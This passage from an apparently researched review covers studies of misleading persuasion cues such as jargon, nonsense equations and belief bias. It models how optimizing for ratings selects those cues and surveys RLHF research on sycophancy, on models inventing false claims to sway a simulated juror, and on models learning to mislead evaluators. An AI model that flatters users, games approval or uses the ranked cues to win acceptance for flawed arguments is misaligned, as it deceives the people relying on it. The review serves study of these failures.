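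There is better evidence that the effect depends on the materials. In the 2015 research, neuroscience raised ratings for only some of the four explanations. Hopkins and colleagues added detail from the next more basic science in each field, and the effect ranged from clearly positive in psychology to negative in social science. Much of the positive evidence on neuroscience, including the preregistered study by Väth and colleagues, relies on the items written in 2008. Rhodes and colleagues found an effect without those items, using mock news articles, but it was mainly on how well readers felt they understood.

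The pooled estimate is also likely too high. Unpublished studies found smaller effects than published ones, a few outliers raised the average, and the two larger experiments from Weisberg's own group found an effect only about half the size of the pooled estimate. Most of the results would still fit a real effect averaging 0.1 to 0.2 for people without relevant training, with larger effects for some texts and for people with little scientific education.

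That estimate applies to neuroscience in explanations of human behaviour. The evidence that people prefer reductive detail in every science is weaker, and Wilson and colleagues could not reproduce those results. Yet in the preregistered experiments described earlier, Cruz and Lombrozo found that technical terms raised ratings of circular explanations by about one point. Their texts named specific chemical processes as causes, while the sentence about testosterone was only added to an account of lizards' behaviour. Detail may impress readers most when an explanation presents it as the cause.

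## Irrelevant mathematics and technical jargon

Like neuroscience, equations and technical terms are scientific-looking details that most readers cannot check, and they appear in many more subjects. Their persuasive effect is harder to explain, because they make a text difficult to read, and research on processing fluency suggests that difficulty should make a text less convincing.

### The nonsense equation

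In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested whether irrelevant mathematics makes research look better. He had moved from pure mathematics to social science, where he felt people admired mathematics without examining it. He recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All reported a postgraduate degree (88% a master's, 12% a doctorate) and some experience reading research reports.

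Each person read the abstracts of two published papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about whether foragers in the Torres Strait share food as insurance against bad days, and the other was about how a prison record affects the job prospects of black and white applicants. Eriksson added a final sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random, that presented a mathematical model, TPP = T₀ − fT₀d² − fTₚd, "to describe sequential effects". He had adapted it from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

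Eriksson then subtracted each person's rating of the plain abstract from their rating of the one with the equation. Half the participants saw the equation in one abstract and half saw it in the other, so any difference in quality between the two papers cancels out. The 95% confidence intervals in the table follow from his averages and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the equation | 95% confidence interval |
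|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

On average, people rated the abstract with the equation higher than the one without it, by 0.22 standard deviations of the differences between each person's two ratings. If these differences follow a normal distribution, about 59% of people rated the abstract with the equation higher. People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed as those who had read between 10 and 100.

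### How much the experiment shows

The difference between fields is fairly well supported. The equation's advantage was 7.9 points larger in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics, science and technology, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points. Eriksson had predicted this difference, although he mentions no preregistration in the paper. He also warns that the groups may differ in something other than mathematical training, since he asked about people's degrees, not how much mathematics they knew.

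The medical subgroup was too small to establish much. It had 16 people, so the equation would have had to raise their ratings by about 8.5 points on average to be statistically significant, which is more than the effect in the humanities. The paper's abstract lists medicine among the fields without the effect, while Mother Jones' *How technical sounding nonsense can boost your career prospects* (2012) reported that the equation significantly raised ratings among people with medical degrees. The data support neither statement, because the medical graduates did not differ detectably from either the scientists or the humanities graduates.

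The mixed "other" group made up 16% of the participants but accounted for almost half of the total advantage. Without this group, the average falls to about 3 points, with a confidence interval that just reaches zero.

Eriksson also did not test an abstract with the added sentence but no equation, which would have shown how much of the effect was due to the mathematics. The abstract with the equation was longer and promised a model that the other did not, and padding alone can raise ratings. In the comments on Language Log's *Prestigious nonsense, tendentious frames*, one reader argued that abstracts often advertise something that only the full paper explains. A reader who can't see how a model of "sequential effects" fits a study of food sharing might still give the researchers some credit for attempting one.

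No one appears to have published a direct replication, so the evidence for a nonsense mathematics effect is one online study, which used one equation and two abstracts, both from the social sciences. This shows that irrelevant mathematics can impress some educated readers, but not how often it does.

The study also does not show that mathematical training protects people in general. The equation was short and plainly out of place, so a trained reader could easily dismiss it. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) complains that in machine learning, a mathematical field, equations tend to persuade reviewers of a paper's technical depth even when they are hard to decipher. One of its authors recalls an experienced colleague advising him to add more equations to a paper. Another admits that he once discussed a mathematical construction of limited relevance to his algorithm,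 which may have made the work look deeper. These are opinions and anecdotes, but they suggest that experts may be swayed by mathematics that is difficult and roughly on topic.

### Jargon in good and bad explanations

The evidence on technical terms is much stronger. In *The seductive allure of technical language*, Silas, Jones and colleagues (2021) surveyed 996 unvaccinated adults in the United Kingdom in December 2020, two weeks after the country approved its first covid-19 vaccine. Each person read one explanation of how vaccination and herd immunity work. The good explanations described how a harmless form of the virus trains the immune system. The circular ones said, for example, that vaccines work because immunized people have the vaccine in their bodies. Technical versions added phrases such as "subcutaneously or intramuscularly".

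On a seven-point quality scale, technical language raised ratings of circular explanations from 5.36 to 5.71 and lowered ratings of good ones from 6.35 to 6.11, which narrowed the gap between them from about 1.0 point to 0.4. The technical versions were longer, but length cannot explain why the same kind of addition helped circular explanations and hurt good ones. The drop for good explanations (p = 0.035) is less certain than the rise for circular ones. Silas and colleagues suggest that months of news coverage had turned the public into lay experts, who found the extra terms a nuisance.

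Technical language had no direct effect on whether people said the explanation made them more likely to get vaccinated. Silas and colleagues report a small indirect effect, in which technical language raised the ratings of circular explanations and higher ratings were associated with greater willingness to get vaccinated. But participants stated their intentions before they rated the explanation, so the intentions may have influenced the ratings instead.

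Cruz and Lombrozo found a similar pattern in three preregistered experiments with about 735 people each. The explanations were circular in one experiment, partial in another and complete in the third. The researchers either added jargon to the plain text or replaced plain words with it, which kept the length the same. The table shows how much jargon changed the average ratings on seven-point scales.

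| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Partial | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

When jargon replaced plain words in a circular explanation, people found it harder to understand but more satisfying. In partial and complete explanations, jargon also made the text harder to understand but never more satisfying.

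Part of the gain from jargon in these experiments comes from comparison, because the same people saw texts with and without it. In a later experiment, Cruz and Lombrozo presented circular explanations as social media posts and had different people rate the plain and technical versions. The technical versions scored only about 0.3 points higher, close to the 0.35 that Silas and colleagues found with a similar design.

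### Needlessly long words

*Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports that 86% of 110 Stanford undergraduates polled admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. The paper's experiments suggest that such language has the opposite effect.

In one of Oppenheimer's experiments, 71 students read part of an application to study English literature and decided whether to admit its author. For the most complex version, Oppenheimer replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in a thesaurus. On a scale from −7 to 7 that combined the decision with the student's confidence, the original essays averaged 0.67 and the most complex ones −2.1. Such substitutions can make prose clumsy as well as difficult, so he also replaced the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with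 shorter ones. Readers of the simplified version rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7, compared with 4.26 among readers of the original.

The paper's statistical evidence is weaker than reported. The paper describes the admissions result as significant at p < 0.05, but its test statistic, F(2, 70) = 2.46, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. The p-value for the dissertation abstract result is almost exactly 0.05. The two results point in the same direction, so they are more believable together than either is alone, but they do not give a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

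*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* reports an experiment with 650 people in which jargon disrupted fluent reading even when the text defined the terms. Jargon also affected how strongly people identified with the science community, which in turn affected how interested they said they were and how well they thought they understood.

### Statements that only sound profound

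Vague statements can impress people even when they contain no technical terms. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) arranged buzzwords at random into grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", and asked people how profound the sentences were. The words are familiar and the grammar is simple, so the sentences are easy to read but hard to interpret.

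This research mostly compares people rather than texts. *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems* (Sepúlveda-Páez, Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues) reviewed 451 articles and pooled the results that met its criteria. It found that people who rate pseudo-profound statements as profound tend to have lower cognitive ability, more faith in intuition and stronger paranormal beliefs, as reported in *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit* (Dolan, 2025).

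Someone who rates empty statements as profound may be unable to tell them from meaningful ones, or may call everything profound. The only replication in FORRT's entry on the 2015 paper examined the link between these ratings and apophenia, the tendency to see patterns where there are none. In one study, the link reflected a poorer ability to tell the two kinds of statement apart, but a second study was less conclusive.

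People can also call a sentence profound without believing it. *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit* (Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar, 2020) came closer to measuring belief by asking people how truthful nonsensical scientific statements were. Across three studies with 1,948 people, those who found scientific nonsense truthful also tended to find vague nonsense profound. Both tendencies were stronger among people who believed more in science. Respect for science may therefore make people more willing to accept something that merely sounds scientific, although a correlation cannot establish that.

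### When difficulty impresses and when it puts readers off

In the fluency experiments, people put more trust in statements that were easier to process, and Oppenheimer's readers thought less of writers who used long words. Yet Eriksson's equation and the jargon in circular explanations raised ratings even though they made the text harder to follow. Researchers have suggested several ways to reconcile these results.

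Eriksson mentions Dan Sperber's "guru effect", in which readers who trust a source take its obscurity as a sign of depth. If this is right, difficult writing should help an author whom readers already admire and harm an unknown one. An experiment by Oppenheimer tests this prediction. He gave 39 students either a simple or a complex translation of a paragraph by Descartes, and told only half of them who had written it.

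| Average rating of the author's intelligence, out of 7 | Simple translation | Complex translation |
|---|---|---|
| Students who knew it was by Descartes | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Students who thought the author was anonymous | 4.7 | 4.0 |

Complexity lowered Descartes's rating by 0.9 points and the anonymous author's by 0.7, so Descartes's reputation did not reduce the drop. But with about ten students in each group, the difference between the two drops has a margin of error of roughly 1.7 points. Descartes's rating for the simple translation was also so high that obscurity could hardly have raised it. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence against the guru effect.

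Children seem to favor obscure language from an early age. McCarthy and Keil found in *Jargon Jinx* that children have some sense of who is an expert and who is easy to understand, but fail to combine the two when judging how good a teacher is.

Cruz and Lombrozo instead propose that readers assume a technical term fills a gap in the explanation. A person who reads that scented candles cause cancer by changing the replication of bladder cells can tell that something is missing. If the text adds "specifically, changing base excision repair", the reader assumes the phrase is the missing part, without knowing what it means. Jargon should then help only explanations with an obvious gap, and in the experiments it helped circular explanations but not complete ones. Invented words such as "dryholysis" should work as well as real terms, and they did in circular explanations. This account also fits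 Oppenheimer's results, because a longer synonym for an ordinary word doesn't seem to add anything new and only takes more effort to read.

Jargon might instead raise ratings by making the author seem competent. Cruz and Lombrozo tested this by asking 1,014 people how expert the source was. Jargon raised perceived expertise for both circular and complete explanations, but it raised satisfaction only for circular ones. If expertise were the whole cause, jargon should also have raised satisfaction with complete explanations, which was only about 4.4 out of 7 and so could have gone higher.

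Some of the conflict still comes from differences in what researchers ask people to rate. The same jargon can make a source seem more expert and a text harder to understand, so a study that measured only one of these effects would be misleading. *From Complexity to Clarity* (2024) varied how simply research summaries were written and found in two experiments that this affected how intelligent the scientists seemed. In the second experiment, the effect on their credibility was only marginal, and the effect on their trustworthiness was no longer significant. Eriksson asked about the quality of research, which is partly a judgement of the researchers' skill, and an equation could suggest skill without making any claim more believable.

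Readers may also excuse difficulty when they think they know its cause. Oppenheimer gave 27 students an application essay, printed for some of them with low toner. Those with the faint, streaky copy rated the author as more intelligent (5.0 against 4.0), apparently because they overcorrected for the poor printing. Readers without mathematical training might similarly blame themselves rather than the author when they cannot follow an equation. That would explain why Eriksson's equation did not put them off, but not why it impressed them. Oppenheimer's result also needs replicating because the sample was small.

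The gap-filling account has the best support, since it rests on large preregistered experiments and predicts both when jargon helps and when it doesn't. It explains the nonsense equation less well, because neither abstract had an obvious gap for a model of "sequential effects" to fill. Jargon of this kind brings the ratings of good and bad explanations closer together, because it raises the ratings of bad ones and leaves those of good ones unchanged or lower. Belief and irrelevant neuroscience, by contrast, mostly seem to raise ratings without making people worse at telling good reasoning from bad. It is less clear whether jargon also makes people believe false claims. Cruz and Lombrozo asked participants how true each explanation seemed, but the main text of their article does not report the answers.

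## Which effects a search for persuasive arguments could use

An optimizer can benefit from even a small effect on one reader's rating. How much the optimizer gains from a feature depends on how much that feature contributes to the differences between ratings.

### Choosing the best-rated of many arguments

Suppose that an argument's rating R is the sum of three independent parts:

R = Q + C + E,

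where Q is the argument's real quality, C is the effect of a misleading cue and E is noise, such as the evaluator's mood. Each part follows a normal distribution with an average of 0, and their standard deviations are q, c and e. The standard deviation of the rating is then

s = √(q² + c² + e²).

If the optimizer keeps the best-rated of n arguments, that argument's average rating is s·mₙ, where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. John D. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives 5.015 as the expected gap between the highest and lowest of 100 draws. The highest and lowest are on average equally far from zero, so m₁₀₀ is half the gap, about 2.51.

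When independent normal variables add up to a high total, each one's expected contribution is proportional to its variance. For the cue,

E[C | R = r] = (c²/s²)·r.

Replacing r with the winner's average rating, s·mₙ, gives the expected cue in the winning argument, and the same step works for quality:

gain in quality = (q²/s)·mₙ and gain in cue = (c²/s)·mₙ.

With n = 100 and standard deviations of 1 for quality, 0.5 for the cue and 1 for noise, s = 1.5. Quality then rises by 2.51 / 1.5 = 1.67, and the cue rises by 0.25 × 2.51 / 1.5 = 0.42. The cue's standard deviation is half that of quality, but its gain is a quarter as large because each gain is proportional to the square of the standard deviation.

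If the conclusion is false, no argument for it is sound. In the extreme case, all the candidates are equally bad, so q = 0, s falls to 1.12, and the cue rises by 0.56. The table also includes two cases in which the optimizer averages 100 evaluators' ratings of each argument, which reduces the noise to 0.1.

| Case | Gain in quality | Gain in cue |
|---|---|---|
| Quality varies, one evaluator per argument | 1.67 | 0.42 |
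| Quality cannot vary, one evaluator per argument | 0 | 0.56 |
| Quality varies, 100 evaluators per argument | 2.23 | 0.56 |
| Quality cannot vary, 100 evaluators per argument | 0 | 1.23 |

Averaging ratings across evaluators reduces the noise from their differing moods, but it doesn't remove the influence of a cue that affects them all. Collecting more ratings therefore helps the optimizer find good arguments if there are any, but it also helps it find misleading ones if there aren't.

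Producing more arguments brings diminishing returns. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), mₙ is at most √(2 ln n), which grows very slowly. Going from 100 arguments to 10,000 makes every gain only about 50% larger.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a similar problem in business decisions. *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example in which three options are all worth zero and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the option with the highest estimate looks 0.85 better than it is, even though each estimate is unbiased.

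### Over-optimization and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen. The model above covers "regressional" Goodhart, in which the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. In the model, quality still rises, but by less than the ratings suggest.

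Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived the same division of gains by variance and tested what happens in practice. They worked with reward models, which are AI systems trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. A large reward model stood in for human judges, and smaller ones learned from its choices. The researchers then picked the answer that a small model scored highest, from as many as 60,000 candidates, and checked how the large model scored it. The large model's score followed

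score = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n),

where d measures the strength of selection, and α and β depend on the small model. The score rises at first and falls once d exceeds α/(2β).

Regressional Goodhart alone would never make the score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to "extremal" Goodhart, in which a rule that works for ordinary answers fails for extreme ones. For instance, a model may learn to score longer answers higher, and then give high scores to answers that are far too long. Human readers could similarly overrate answers with too much technical detail. But the experiment had no human judges, and Gao and colleagues note that it leaves out cases where people prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want.

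*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) supports the simple model. Its experiments also used a large reward model in place of people, and optimization behaved much like choosing among independent normal variables with noisy comparisons. The paper's formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. Under this formula, stronger selection stops helping unless the amount of preference data also grows.

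Real arguments could break the model's assumptions in several ways. For example, flawed arguments may vary more in their appeal than sound ones, because their writers can say whatever they like. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats selection as a contest between the best-scoring correct answers and the best-scoring incorrect ones. Suppose sound arguments have an average rating of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while flawed ones have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With ten of each, the best sound argument scores 2.54 on average and the best flawed one 2.31. With 100 of each, the averages are 3.51 and 3.76, so the larger search is more likely to select a flawed argument.

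Rare but very large errors are another danger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that optimizing a measure does little harm when its errors follow a normal distribution, but can damage the goal when very large errors are more common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion. The danger seems smaller with human ratings, since no cue can raise a rating above the top of a seven-point scale. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also consider goals with an upper limit, where quality can level off while the measure keeps rising. Arguments may be closer to this case, because an argument cannot be better than sound.

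Cues and quality are also rarely independent. If their covariance is k, quality rises by (q² + k)·mₙ/s and the cue by (c² + k)·mₙ/s, where s² now includes an extra 2k. With a correlation of 0.5 in the worked example, quality rises by 1.89 and the cue by 0.76, because good arguments tend to have the cue. Quality can fall only if the cue varies more than quality and mostly accompanies bad arguments. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a related result, that optimizing a measure still improves the goal if the goal varies more than the error.

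### What makes an effect usable

The spread c is the product of two things: how much a feature changes ratings, and how much the feature varies among the candidate arguments. If a share p of the arguments contain the feature and the rest do not, then

c = b·√(p(1 − p)),

where b is the change in rating. For a given b, c is largest when half the arguments contain the feature. It is zero when all of them do, because the optimizer then has nothing to choose between.

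If half of 100 arguments contain a feature with an effect size of 0.25, the argument rated most persuasive will contain it about 65% of the time. With an effect size of 0.84, which is how much belief shifts judgements of syllogisms, the figure is about 90%. An optimizer that learns from its winners can increase these shares. If each new batch contains the weaker feature as often as the previous winners did, the share among winners rises from 65% to 78% and then 87%.

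Five conditions follow for an effect that an optimizer could use to make people accept flawed arguments:

- Size on agreement: the feature makes people accept the conclusion, and does not only make the explanation more satisfying. An optimizer that collects satisfaction ratings will select features that raise satisfaction, whether or not they change anyone's mind.
- Room to vary: some candidate arguments have more of the feature than others.
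- Availability for a false conclusion: a writer can include the feature without having a sound argument.
- Persistence: experts and careful readers respond to it too. If half the evaluators raise their ratings and half lower them by the same amount, the average b is zero.
- Adding to other cues: the feature still raises ratings when others are present. Independent cues add their variances, so four with a standard deviation of 0.25 gain as much in total as one with 0.5.

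The table scores the six effects on these conditions. The scores are judgements based on the experiments described earlier.

| Effect | Size on agreement | Room to vary | Available for a false conclusion | Persists among experts and careful readers | Adds to other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias | High: belief moves judgements of validity about as much as validity does | High if the optimizer can choose the conclusion, low if not | High for popular errors, low for claims people reject | Medium: smaller in reflective people, but still large | Unclear: the study that combined it with neuroscience had no version without neuroscience |
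| Repetition | Medium: clear for single claims, less certain for arguments | Medium: a text can restate a claim, but with diminishing returns | High: it helps false statements about as much as true ones | Low: judging a claim at first sight largely prevents it for a while | Medium: it can make premises more believable |
| Legibility | Low: the original effect was small and failed to replicate | Low: nearly all text is already legible | High: any text can use clear print | Unclear: there is little evidence | Unclear: it may produce the same feeling of ease as repetition |
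| Illusion of explanatory depth | Low: people who lose the illusion mostly keep their opinions | High: a writer can add a tidy summary or leave out a hard step | High: a flawed argument can feel clear | Medium: experts have it too, but explaining an argument back weakens it | High: readers who feel they understand have less reason to check for any flaw |
| Irrelevant neuroscience | Low: it affects satisfaction more than agreement | Medium: it suits mainly explanations of behaviour | High: the detail need not support anything | Low among neuroscientists, higher among careful readers from other fields | Low: brain pictures add little to neuroscience in the text |
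| Irrelevant mathematics and jargon | Unclear: most studies measured satisfaction or quality | High: most subjects have technical terms | High: jargon helps circular explanations most | Medium: scientists ignored one nonsense equation, but harder mathematics may impress them | Medium: jargon also makes the source seem more expert |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a very low score in one column can make the others irrelevant. Any argument can be made legible, so legibility gives the optimizer almost nothing to select. Belief bias is by far the most useful effect when the optimizer can choose the conclusion. When it can't, jargon is the most promising, since it is easy to vary and helps bad explanations more than good ones, though it may improve ratings without changing beliefs. The illusion of explanatory depth would mainly support other effects, by making readers less likely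 to check.

### Free and fixed conclusions

An optimizer that is free to choose its conclusion can get high ratings just by arguing for what people already believe. Many of its conclusions may be true, but this does harm when the popular belief is false, or when readers treat the argument as new evidence for what they already thought.

A search that optimizes for evaluators' ratings will favour conclusions they already accept. A search that optimizes for how far each argument changes their beliefs will favour conclusions they doubt or have no opinion about, because arguments for what they already believe hardly change their beliefs.

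A lawyer or a campaign office usually has to defend a fixed conclusion. If evaluators disbelieve it, every candidate argument gets the same penalty, so choosing among the arguments can't remove it. A penalty of 0.84 standard deviations, as with syllogisms, comes to about 0.94 in the worked example where quality cannot vary. Choosing the best of 100 arguments raises the cue by 0.56, which offsets about 60% of the penalty. With a cue half as strong, it offsets less than 20%. With the stronger cue, an optimizer that averaged 100 ratings per argument could offset the whole penalty, but it would need 10,000 ratings in total.

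An optimizer with a fixed conclusion can still exploit belief bias in the steps leading to it. It can choose premises that the audience accepts and split a doubtful inference into smaller ones that each look believable. It can also invent evidence. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to argue for conviction in historical criminal trials, rewarding them mainly for how far they changed a simulated juror's belief. When the juror began with a 10% belief in conviction, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. By the end of training, nearly every trial with this sceptical juror contained false information, compared with 73% of trials with a neutral one. The juror was also a language model, so the experiment can't show whether people would have believed the invented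 claims.

Arguments can persuade people who initially disagree with them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models argue for assigned positions in conversations with British adults. The conversations moved opinions by 9.4 percentage points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at first. People who already agree have less room to move, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, disbelieving a conclusion makes an argument for it look worse but doesn't necessarily stop the argument from changing people's minds.

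### How well the search would work in practice

Effects measured in the laboratory may not be additive in real arguments. Exaggerated results are also a problem, because in the model, an effect that is really half as large as published gives the search only about a quarter of the gain.

Studies of political advertising give some idea of what such a search might find. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed tests of 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Features such as a negative tone, an appeal to anger or a testimonial did not reliably predict which advertisements worked, and what worked in one election often failed in another. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, found small effects across 59 experiments.

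These findings make it hard to compile a fixed list of persuasive techniques, but they are less of a problem for an optimizer, which can test each text without knowing why it works. In the data from Hewitt and colleagues, the true effects of advertisements had a standard deviation about half as large as their average. In the 2020 presidential race, the average advertisement moved vote choice by 0.8 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If a campaign could measure effects without error, the best of ten such advertisements would move vote choice by about 1.3 points. Real tests contain error, so the advertisement they identified as best would have a smaller effect on average, and effects outside a survey are probably much smaller.

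Hackenburg and colleagues tested selection directly. At each turn, a reward model trained on earlier conversations chose from at least 12 candidate replies the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This increased the persuasive effect of open-source models by 2.3 percentage points, but that of commercial models by only 0.6. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies may have differed less from one another, which would fit the condition that a feature must be able to vary. Selection also lowered the open-source models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

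Obvious tricks may backfire. Readers can become suspicious of heavy repetition, and using long words needlessly can make an author seem less intelligent. In the same experiments, telling a model to reframe an issue in moral terms made it less persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. But an optimizer that measures ratings will drop whatever lowers them, so if evaluators rate clumsy padding poorly, it will keep the padding they don't notice.

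Evaluators might also learn to resist persuasion. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that language models became less persuasive over repeated interactions with the same people, whereas human persuaders did not. If familiarity weakens a cue, the search has to keep finding new cues.

Selection also favours real quality. In the worked example, quality rises four times as much as the cue, so choosing the best-rated argument is much better than choosing one at random. Wei and colleagues found that appeals to logic, as well as invented evidence, were among the strategies associated with larger changes in belief. This advantage exists only if there are better arguments to find, and the evaluators may have no way of knowing whether there are. In one of the experiments on incentivized persuasion, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried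 to persuade people to choose assigned answers on a quiz. It made them more accurate when the assigned answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

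## What systems trained on human approval have learned

Companies that build chatbots use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on a large scale. In RLHF, a language model learns to write answers that score highly with a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. This training can reward anything that makes an answer look good.

### Agreement in the preference data

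Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when it should not. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested. The assistants gave an argument more positive feedback when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3, an early model, wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time.

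To find out whether human choices encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted the model

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how much the feature matters, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability. The model correctly predicted 71% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

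No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%, an effect size of about 0.2. This is similar to the effect of irrelevant neuroscience. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped. But the effects add up, and under this model an answer with four features worth 6 points each would win 72% of the time.

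These results are correlations, and agreeing with someone is often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated cases by whether the user's claim was correct. They used a language model to grade answers in three sets of human comparisons. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

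| User's claim | Anthropic's comparisons | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Refuted moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

If we leave out ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two sets and 52% in the third. Much of that preference was for agreement with true claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that people reward flattery, although a model could still learn from justified agreement that agreeing is always rewarded.

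The largest figure, 23.4 points for refuted moral claims, comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask their own questions and vote on the answers. Voters were usually judging replies to their own claims, so belief bias or myside bias could well be responsible. But nobody tested the cause, and the narrower categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, which would make the margin of error about 13 points.

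Sycophancy can also arise without a human evaluator. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. They also trained a small model on scores from an AI judge. The small model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often when the judge's instructions emphasized qualities such as supportiveness and empathy than when they de-emphasized them.

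Optimizing for human preferences does not increase every kind of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to choose the best of up to 32 answers. The chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong belief or repeat a user's mistake. When they trained a model against the same reward model, it repeated users' mistakes and gave biased feedback more often. The model showed some sycophancy before that training, so earlier stages must have contributed.

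Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people prefer well-written answers that agree with someone else's false belief. They collected 266 misconceptions and, for each, selected the most convincing of 4,096 answers that agreed with it. Crowdworkers without internet access compared this answer with one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. For the hardest ones, the Claude 2 reward model scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction gave no explanation, it scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time across all misconceptions, which suggests that it rewarded detail as well as agreement. Since the crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, persuasive writing explains their mistakes better than a wish to hear their own views confirmed.

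### How people rate models that agree with them

Experiments that vary how agreeable a model is give stronger evidence about cause. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality, both in hypothetical cases and in live conversations. They also trusted the model's competence and integrity more.

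*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes another experiment, from 2025, in which agreeable models left people with more extreme and more certain attitudes. These people also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic, and still considered the models' answers better. In a related study, people rated sycophantic models as less biased. This makes sycophancy hard to correct through ratings, because evaluators who mistake agreement for impartiality have no reason to rate agreeable answers lower.

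Agreement can raise people's ratings of an AI model, but too much can lower them. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), trust and perceived competence rose as responses went from critical to neutral or affirmative, then fell when the responses became openly sycophantic. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Participants rated the most sycophantic model higher for respect than an "objective" one (an average of 4.47 against 3.66), but they trusted the baseline model most and were most satisfied with it (4.41, against 3.76 for the objective model). An optimizer that learned from such ratings would probably settle on moderate agreement, which is harder to notice than flattery.

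These studies test whether agreement raises ratings, but not why. Belief bias may be responsible, or the user may enjoy the approval. Researchers could separate the two by having one model endorse the user's conclusion coldly and another reject it warmly.

### Training that raised approval of wrong answers

Preference data show what people chose, but rarely whether they chose wrongly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) counted evaluators' mistakes on two tasks with known answers, before and after the model was trained with RLHF.

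In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked and could run their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged responses to 250 questions without knowing whether the model had produced each one before or after training, and they earned more when they were right.

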